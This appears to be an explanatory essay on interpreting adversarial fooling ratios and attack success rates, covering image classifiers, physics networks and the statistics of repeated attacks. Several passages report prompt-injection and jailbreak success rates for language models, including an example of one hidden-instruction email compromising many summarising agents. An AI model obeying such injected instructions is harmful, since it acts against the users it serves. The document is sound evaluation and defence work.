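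Ozbulak and colleagues suggest leaving out images from both ends of the ranking. They report that this reduced the largest range from 12.5 to 7.6 points, although the random range for AlexNet and SqueezeNet was 13.6 points. But the trimmed ratio describes only images of medium difficulty. Sampling each level of difficulty in proportion to its share of the images also reduces the error, and it keeps every kind of image. If half of the images have a ratio of 20 per cent and half have 80 per cent, 1,000 images drawn at random give a standard error of 1.6 points, while 500 drawn at random from each half give 1.3 points.

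### Testing only on inputs that every network gets right

Ozbulak and colleagues kept only the images that all seven networks classified correctly, which let them compare the networks on identical inputs but discarded 62 per cent of the validation set. They call the result a best-case analysis because at least one network misclassified each discarded image.

The filter probably lowers the ratio most for the best networks. Suppose a strong network is right on 40,000 of the 50,000 images, and an attack flips 30 per cent of the 19,025 shared images and 50 per cent of the other 20,975, which are harder. Its fooling ratio is then 40.5 per cent over all the images it gets right, but 30 per cent over the shared ones. Adding another weak network to the comparison would shrink the shared set and probably lower the strong network's ratio further, even though the strong network and the attack were unchanged.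 A weak network's ratio would hardly change, because most of the images it gets right are in the shared set.

The shared images work well for a paired comparison of networks. *JevAdvBench* instead uses the images that each network classifies correctly, which work well for describing that network alone. Both choices are valid, and a study can report results for both.

### Why wrong answers change sooner

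In *MiniFool*, Flek and colleagues attacked right and wrong answers separately. For each input x, the attack looks for an altered version x′ that minimises

λ = (1/N) Σ [(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ÷ σᵢ]² + β(f(x′) − g)².

The first term is the average squared change over the N features, with each change measured in units of that feature's uncertainty σᵢ. In the second term, f is the score of the class the network originally predicted, and g is the attacker's goal for that score, usually 0. The weight β is normally 1. Each σᵢ is the feature's nominal uncertainty multiplied by a scale s, so doubling s divides the first term by four for the same change.

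If a change would lower the score from 0.95 to 0.10, the second term would fall from 0.90 to 0.01, so the change is worth making if it raises the first term by less than 0.89. Because the second term starts at 1 or less, the attack never makes an average squared change above 1. The scale s therefore works much like ε, in units of measurement uncertainty, although a few features can still move a long way if the rest barely move.

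One comparison used about 200 digits that a network had misread and 200 that it had read correctly. Under attack, the scores of the misread digits fell much faster, and about 80 per cent of them ended up with the correct label. The network's accuracy was over 98 per cent, so 200 misread digits would be roughly all of its errors on the standard 10,000 test digits.

Using equal numbers of inputs that the model classifies correctly and incorrectly helps show the difference between the two groups, but a label-change rate pooled over both would be misleading. In the earlier example, the label changed for 60 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. At those rates, the pooled rate would be 35 per cent in a half-and-half sample but 11 per cent on the full test set.

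Much of the difference comes from how far inputs lie from the decision boundary. An accurate classifier places most inputs well inside the region for their class, and most of its errors fall just across the boundary. For example, in the invented classifier S, whose signed boundary distances had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, correctly classified inputs lie 2.06 from the boundary on average and misclassified inputs lie 0.37 from it. At ε = 0.5, a perfect attack that pushes inputs away from their currently predicted class changes the prediction for 4.5 per cent of the correctly classified inputs and 73 per cent of the misclassified ones.

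### Neutrinos and b-jets

Flek and colleagues developed the MiniFool attack for IceCube, a neutrino detector with 5,160 light sensors in the ice at the South Pole. In 2024 IceCube reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, where it expected 0.5 background events. Neural networks selected the seven from images of the light that each sensor recorded over time. Nobody knows the true class of a real event, so a strict fooling ratio can't be calculated for these events. MiniFool can still measure how much each input can change before the network's prediction changes.

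The nominal uncertainty was 10 per cent of the signal in each pixel, roughly the experimental value. At s = 1, the attack changed the classification of one of the seven candidates. The other six classifications changed only when s reached about 10, which would mean an uncertainty as large as the signal, and the experiment excludes that. In simulations, the classification of electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos typically changed at an s of about 1 or less, while real tau neutrinos needed much larger values.

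A fooling ratio of one in seven is nearly useless as an estimate, since its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.4 to 58 per cent. The result is more informative about the one event that was fooled, which behaves like a typical mistake. With 0.5 background events expected, there is a 39 per cent chance of at least one, so a mistake among the seven would be no surprise, but the attack can't prove that this event is the mistake.

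The *MiniFool* study also covers b-jets, jets that begin as bottom quarks. It uses DeepJet, a network from CMS, one of the Large Hadron Collider's experiments, with more than 600 inputs. The uncertainties of so many inputs are hard to quantify, so Flek and colleagues set them all to 1 on a normalised scale. As a result, s has no physical meaning in this test. They attacked a million simulated jets with only ten steps each. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.932 to 0.887 at s = 0.0003, and to 0.752 at s = 1.

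They then chose 200 jets that the network had labelled as b-jets with a score of at least 87 per cent. Half of those labels were wrong. The attack had up to 1,000 steps, a hundred times as many as on the full set. The scores of the wrongly labelled jets again fell sooner, although both groups had started with high scores, so a high score does not guarantee a large boundary distance. Despite the extra steps, most of the change came at larger values of s than in the full set, presumably because the selection had removed the uncertain predictions.

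### Differences between classes

The mix of classes in a test set also affects the ratio. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks with smooth perturbations, in which neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts. They counted only images that the network had classified correctly. At the smoothest of three settings, the fooling ratio for the network VGG-F was 6.5 per cent for automobiles and 52.1 per cent for birds. A test set with nine automobiles for every bird would therefore give about 11 per cent, and one with nine birds for every automobile about 48 per cent. (They report 37.6 per cent for all classes together, which is hard to reconcile with ten class ratios that average 33.4 per cent.)

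For another network, ResNet-18, automobiles were again the hardest class to flip, at 2.2 per cent, but this time dogs were the easiest, at 52.7 per cent. The easiest class also changed with the smoothness of the perturbation.

Adversarial training doesn't remove these differences. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy falls from 83.8 per cent on clean inputs to 47.0 per cent under AutoAttack, which gives a fooling ratio of 43.9 per cent. In the worst class, accuracy under attack is 18.8 per cent. Every class has a clean accuracy of at least 65.4 per cent, so the fooling ratio for the worst class is at least 71 per cent. The paper's training method, which gives more weight to classes with a higher loss, raises accuracy under attack in the worst class to 32.3 per cent and lowers the average only slightly, to 46.6 per cent.

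Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, looked for the same pattern in 17 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Their score, which needs no attack, is an average of guaranteed lower bounds on boundary distance rather than a fooling ratio. Cats had the lowest score in 76 per cent of the networks, and automobiles had the highest in 10 of the 17. Shah and colleagues suggest that these differences come more from the data than from the training. This is plausible, since cats resemble dogs closely, while automobiles resemble few of the other classes.

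They also found that networks with higher overall scores tend to have larger gaps between classes. Some of this may be arithmetic, because a network whose scores are close to zero in every class can't have a large gap.

The fooling ratio for one class uses fewer inputs than the overall ratio, so it has a larger sampling error. If a test contains 12 correctly classified examples of a rare class and an attack flips none, the true ratio could still be 22 per cent. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), a paper on networks that compare images of the same place from different dates, warns that a low success rate for a rare class doesn't establish robustness. The same is true of a class that the network handles badly without any attack.

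Reporting only the worst of many classes tends to exaggerate vulnerability. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reports 1 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack for the worst class in CIFAR-100. Each class has 100 test images, so this means one image was classified correctly, and among 100 classes some will score below their true accuracy by chance.

### A million images

Much larger test sets nearly eliminate sampling error, but they can introduce a new selection effect. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected a million captioned pictures from the web, after removing broken files and outliers, and used them to attack five of the highest-ranked ImageNet networks on RobustBench. The pictures had no ImageNet labels, so the researchers measured how often the prediction stayed the same, which is one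 minus the label-change rate.

More than 59 per cent of predictions stayed the same on ImageNet's test images, but fewer than 19 per cent did on the million web pictures, where the five networks also ranked in a different order. Xie and colleagues describe this as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation.

The source of the pictures is a much better explanation than their number. Under AutoAttack, only 16.3 to 17.6 per cent of predictions on a random 10,000 of the web pictures stayed the same, depending on the network. A sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.4 points at that rate, so using a million could hardly have changed the result. But many web pictures probably show things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a network that has to choose among those classes may do so with little confidence. Such a picture has no correct label, so the attack can't turn a right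 prediction into a wrong one, and the label-change rate is a poor guide to the strict fooling ratio.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and also tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. Given 32 captions to choose from, CLIP was right 73.7 per cent of the time on unaltered pictures and 21.2 per cent under attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, which is a fooling ratio of 71 per cent. But CLIP is a different model doing a different task, so this result doesn't show how the five networks would do on web pictures that do belong to one of their classes.

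Large test sets also restrict the choice of attack. Xie and colleagues estimated that AutoAttack would take several months on the full million images, so they used their own form of projected gradient descent, which takes about 3 per cent as long. Projected gradient descent with the ordinary cross-entropy loss left 3.6 to 11.9 percentage points more predictions unchanged than their attack did. Those differences are many times the sampling error for 10,000 images, so except for very small ratios and rare classes, an evaluator with spare computing time would usually gain more from a stronger attack than from another 990,000 images.

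## Is a fooling ratio of 2 per cent a small risk?

A fooling ratio of 2 per cent means that the attack leaves 98 of every 100 correct answers unchanged. To conclude that the risk is small, we have to assume that the inputs under attack resemble the test inputs and that the attacker gets only one try. We also have to assume that the classifier handles few enough inputs for 2 per cent of them to be a small number, and that a typical mistake does little harm. Any of these assumptions can fail. Treating the ratio as the chance that something will go wrong can also overstate the risk, because the ratio describes only what happens once an attack is under way.

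### Attackers who choose the input

Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 test inputs right and an attack flips 20 of them, always the same 20. An attacker who has to alter one of the 1,000 at random succeeds 2 per cent of the time, but one who can choose the input will pick one of the 20 and succeed every time. It takes about 50 tries on average to find one, and an attacker with a copy of the model can make them in private, so the system's owner never sees the failed attempts.

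Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that the usual robustness measure is an average over randomly drawn inputs, not a worst-case guarantee. They sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example | Who supplies the starting input? |
|---|---|---|
| A change that nobody could notice | None found | Someone else |
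| Any change that preserves the content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector | Someone else |
| Anything that looks unsuspicious | A disguise to get past a camera that looks for banned people | The attacker |
| Anything with the required content | Spam, malware | The attacker |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | The attacker |

The fooling ratio fits the first two rows best. A pirate has to stream a particular fight, but a spammer can use any email that carries the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case for the first row, although most research on small perturbations assumes something close to it.

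Even an attacker who can't choose the input may have more freedom than the test allowed. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, since the viewers won't mind. To imitate this, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks at its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. When they left the digit alone but changed the background pixels without limit, the network failed on every image. They also drew lines across the digit at random angles, which required no knowledge of the model and caused an error after a median of six queries.

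In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. The fooling ratio excludes inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 95 per cent and a fooling ratio of 2 per cent is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs before a perturbation attack and 6.9 per cent after it, so most of the inputs an attacker could use need no perturbation. A defence that lowers both the fooling ratio and clean accuracy makes the test set attack easier.

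Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with his colleagues about how to count errors. He argues that for security, the number of errors matters less than how easy they are to find and whether they can be repeated and carry over to other models. On that view, errors that a simple method finds reliably could be worse at a 2 per cent ratio than scattered errors at a higher one.

An attacker can still find errors when the error rate is very low. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work on an artificial dataset in which an adversary reliably found errors even though the network's test error was below one in a hundred million. That result relies on a tight link between test error and distance to the decision boundary, which had not been shown to hold for photographs.

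An attacker can also reuse a single success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1 discusses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. One successful email, sent to a thousand inboxes, compromises every agent that summarises it, but a test on many different emails would count it as one failure.

### Repeated attempts

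If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2 per cent, that chance is 18 per cent for 10 tries, 64 per cent for 50 and 87 per cent for 100.

The formula fails when the same inputs flip every time. The table shows three ways to get an average first-try success rate of 2 per cent, and what happens in each case when the attacker keeps trying the same input.

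| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every input | 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 4% for half of the inputs, 0% for the rest | 2% | 17% | 44% | 49% |
| 100% for 2% of the inputs, 0% for the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If tries on the same input are independent, the success rate after k tries is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k over the inputs. For a given average p, this is highest when every input has the same p, so the simple formula gives an upper limit.

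An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer each time it sees the same altered image, so repeating an identical attack belongs in the last row. If an attacker instead tries 100 inputs drawn at random, the chance that at least one flips is 87 per cent in all three cases.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second try can succeed where the first failed. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a prompt injection success rate of 17.8 per cent for one attempt in one setting, rising to 78.6 per cent by the 200th. For the earlier Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rate would be 38 per cent for ten attempts and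 99 per cent for a hundred. The shortfall at a hundred suggests that some cases were much harder than others, as in the middle row of the table.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this variation in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, under 49 settings that controlled the randomness of its word choice. On average, a single try succeeded about 20 per cent of the time under all but the most random settings. But as randomness increased, more requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries, because fewer had almost no chance of succeeding.

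Trying repeatedly can also get an attacker caught. Gilmer and colleagues mention that a social media site might ban someone after the first attempt to upload a forbidden picture. If each failed try leads to a ban with probability b, an attacker who continues until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

p ÷ [1 − (1 − p)(1 − b)].

If p is 2 per cent for every try, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is 2 per cent if every failure leads to a ban, 17 per cent if one in ten does, and 67 per cent if one in a hundred does. The owner of a system can therefore greatly reduce the risk by banning attackers after more of their failures, without changing the classifier, as long as banned attackers can't open new accounts.

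A long run of failed attacks doesn't prove that a system is safe. After 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed in one case, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. If the attempts were a random sample of one kind of attack, the success rate for that kind is probably below 0.05 per cent, but the sample provides no such limit for a more skilled attacker.

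### Can success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the rates measure comparable quantities (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined fails the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own attack on a language model and 31 per cent for a rival, but its own attack had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. With 392 independent tries, a 1 per cent chance of success per try becomes a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. They also found that when they sent each request in another set 50 times without altering it, 83 per cent of the requests succeeded. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent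 on the same model, although the two studies judged success differently.

A figure of 2 per cent can describe very different systems, depending on how many attempts it covers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. A system with an independent 2 per cent chance of being fooled on each attempt would reach 26 per cent after 15. HEART Library's *Evaluation Metrics*, a guide to testing models, recommends evaluating attacks as a function of effort, including the number of queries.

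The second condition can fail when a person or another model has to judge whether an attack succeeded. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each, but it reports 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. On the first system, it recognises 76 per cent of real successes and wrongly counts 16 per cent of failures as successes. On the second, it recognises 90 per cent of real successes and wrongly counts 30 per cent of failures.

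Failed attacks that are wrongly counted as successes matter most when the success rate is low. A judge that makes this mistake on 2 per cent of failed attacks would report a success rate of 2 per cent for a system that nobody had fooled. This problem doesn't arise with image classifiers, because a program can check whether the predicted class has changed.

### Rare signals in a large background

A small ratio can produce many mistakes if the classifier handles enough inputs. Suppose a particle physics dataset contains 1,000 signal events and 1,000,000 background events, all correctly classified at first. Flipping 2 per cent of each class removes 20 signal events from the selected sample and adds 20,000 false ones, so the share of real signal in the sample falls from 100 per cent to less than 5 per cent. Flipping just 0.1 per cent of the background would add as many false signals as there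 are real ones.

The overall ratio also does not show which class the attack affects. If the attack flipped every signal event and no background event, the ratio would be only 0.1 per cent, but the analysis would have lost all of its signal.

In practice, physicists searching for a rare process set a strict threshold on the classifier's score, which leaves fewer background events close to it. This reduces the risk, because the events that Flek and colleagues flipped in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics* lay mostly near the threshold. A ratio measured at one threshold may therefore not hold at another.

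A precision measurement can be affected even without a huge background. Physicists work out how many top-quark pairs a collider has produced by dividing the number they select by the signal efficiency. Suppose they use the efficiency of 0.600 that Flek and colleagues found for unaltered events, but the true efficiency is 0.580, the value found under attack. Out of 1,000 pairs they would select 580 and infer 967, which is 3.3 per cent too few. The relative loss of efficiency was 1.6 per cent for the network that classified jets and 2.2 per cent for the one that classified missing energy.

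Whether 3.3 per cent matters depends on the other errors. Physicists usually combine independent uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Adding 3.3 per cent in this way would raise an uncertainty of 10 per cent to only 10.5 per cent, but it would raise one of 1 per cent to about 3.5 per cent. Flek and colleagues say that such effects should ideally be smaller than the established uncertainties. Effects of the size they found would be too large for measurements that aim at an accuracy of about 1 per cent.

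### Mistakes that cost more than others

The fooling ratio counts every flip equally, whatever its consequences. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where losing an important email is worse than letting an advertisement through. Mopuri and colleagues make a similar objection about images, since confusing two breeds of dog is usually less serious than misreading a stop sign. Besides the rank-based fooling rate described earlier, they propose two measures that count a flip only if the new class is sufficiently unlike the old one.

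One measure compares meanings. It uses WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree, and a score called Wu–Palmer similarity:

similarity = 2 × (depth of the nearest shared ancestor) ÷ (sum of the two depths).

Two dog breeds at level 10 of the tree score 0.9 if their nearest shared ancestor is at level 9. Two objects at level 10 score 0.4 if their nearest shared ancestor is at level 4. A flip counts if the score is below 0.7, which is true of about 95 per cent of pairs of ImageNet classes.

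The other measure estimates the visual similarity of two classes from the network's last layer, where each class has a list of weights. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A flip counts if the cosine is below 0.1, which again covers about 95 per cent of pairs of classes.

On four ImageNet networks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack generally caused the mildest mistakes despite their high fooling ratios. Universal perturbations consistently did more damage by the first measure than attacks computed separately for each image. Universal perturbations tend to push many images into the same few classes. With one such perturbation, GoogLeNet put all 50,000 validation images into 17 per cent of the classes. Projected gradient descent had fooling ratios above 85 per cent, but some of the label changes it caused were between similar classes, such as the 117 dog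 breeds that make up about 12 per cent of ImageNet's classes.

Measuring damage by meaning and by appearance can give different results. DeepFool made GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit, which are far apart in meaning but have similar bumpy surfaces. Among the four networks, ResNet-152 had the least damage when measured by meaning and the most when measured by appearance. Neither measure shows how harmful a mistake would be. An edible mushroom and a poisonous one may be close in both meaning and appearance, but confusing them could kill someone.

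Tests of language models have a related problem when the requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, might violate it for seven and would not for two. The study that used these requests had reported success rates above 80 per cent in that category, but those rates are weak evidence of danger.

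Differences in the cost of each mistake can outweigh differences in the fooling ratio. If an attack flips 90 per cent of inputs and each mistake costs £1, the average cost is 90p per input. If another attack flips only 2 per cent, but one in 20 of those mistakes costs £10,000, the average is at least £10 per input.

### When a high ratio does little harm

The fooling ratio is not a probability of harm. A classifier with a ratio of 90 per cent does no extra harm if nobody attacks it. Nor does the ratio give the probability that errors in a simulation will do harm. Flek and colleagues describe their result as an envelope, a limit on how far performance could shift within the assumed uncertainties, and say that it is not a "guaranteed bias in nature". The ratio of 0.89 that Bechtle and colleagues found for Higgs events is not a forecast either.

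How often attacks happen can also decide whether a defence is worthwhile. If a share q of inputs is under attack, a classifier's accuracy in use is (1 − q)A + qR, where A is its clean accuracy and R its robust accuracy. A defence that lowers A and raises R pays off only if

q > (loss in A) ÷ (loss in A + gain in R).

A defence that lowers clean accuracy by 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by 40 points, for example, reduces total errors only when more than 11 per cent of inputs are under attack. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which the break-even point for one defence was 7.1 per cent. If attacks are rarer than that, the defended network makes more mistakes overall than the undefended one, even though it has the lower fooling ratio. The comparison used an attack with only ten steps, so a stronger attack could move the break-even point.

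Attackers may also have easier options. Researchers often warn that small changes to a stop sign could fool a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues note that knocking the sign over is easier and always works. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow down in the wind. If a car does this safely, a high fooling ratio for its sign classifier may add little danger.

Limits on what a system can do also reduce the harm. WorkOS, a software company, argues that a language model in a narrow coding environment can do little damage even when an attack has completely fooled it. A person who checks every decision can make a high fooling ratio harmless, as long as the alteration doesn't fool them too.

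A ratio of 2 per cent is easiest to accept when outsiders can't choose the inputs, failed attempts have consequences, and mistakes are easy to reverse. Companies use malware detectors even though they expect a determined attacker to beat them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, such detectors are still useful against known malware from unsophisticated attackers, or for sending files to the right expert. But where a mistake could do irreversible damage, Willison advises against deploying a system that is vulnerable to prompt injection, even if attacks are very hard to carry out. Anthropic, as quoted by WorkOS, said of a 1 per cent success rate against its browser agent that it "still represents meaningful risk".

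### From a ratio to expected harm

An evaluator needs several other numbers to estimate expected harm from a fooling ratio. As an example with invented values, suppose a bank uses a classifier to detect forged documents.

| Quantity | Value | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Forged documents per year, N | 10,000 | Fraud records |
| Share altered to fool the classifier, q | 10% | Investigations, judgement |
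| Share of forgeries detected without alteration, A | 95% | Ordinary testing |
| Chance that an attack on a detectable forgery succeeds, s | 2% | Fooling ratio, adjusted for choice of input and repeated tries |
| Share of successful attacks that later checks miss, m | 25% | Audits |
| Average cost of a missed forgery, C | £4,000 | Loss records |

The expected extra harm per year is

H = N × q × A × s × m × C.

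With one try per forgery and no choice of input, s is the fooling ratio, and H = 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.25 × £4,000 = £19,000. The ratio must come from forgeries, not from all documents, and from an attack at least as strong as the forgers' own. (A measured ratio is only a lower bound, so a better attack could raise the figure.)

Changing the other quantities can matter far more than changing the ratio:

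| Situation | s | q | Expected extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try, no choice of input | 2% | 10% | £19,000 |
| 50 independent tries at 2% each | 64% | 10% | £604,000 |
| Forgers know which documents will flip | 100% | 10% | £950,000 |
| Fooling ratio of 90%, but attacks are rare | 90% | 0.1% | £8,550 |

A ratio of 90 per cent in the last row does less than half as much harm as a ratio of 2 per cent in the first. The classifier's ordinary mistakes may also cost more than the attacks. It misses 5 per cent of unaltered forgeries, or 500 a year, and if later checks miss a quarter of those too, the cost is £500,000. Improving clean accuracy by one percentage point would save about £100,000, which is more than the bank would save by eliminating the attacks in the first situation.

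Adding up costs in this way works best when forgeries succeed or fail independently, so that the losses roughly average out over a year. An error in a simulation affects a whole analysis at once. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the efficiency was really 0.580 instead of 0.600, the expected error in the number of top-quark pairs would be 0.33 per cent. The actual error would be either zero or 3.3 per cent, and collecting more data wouldn't reduce it. An adversarial attack can estimate the size of the possible error, 3.3 per cent, but the 10 per cent probability has to come from other evidence about the simulation.
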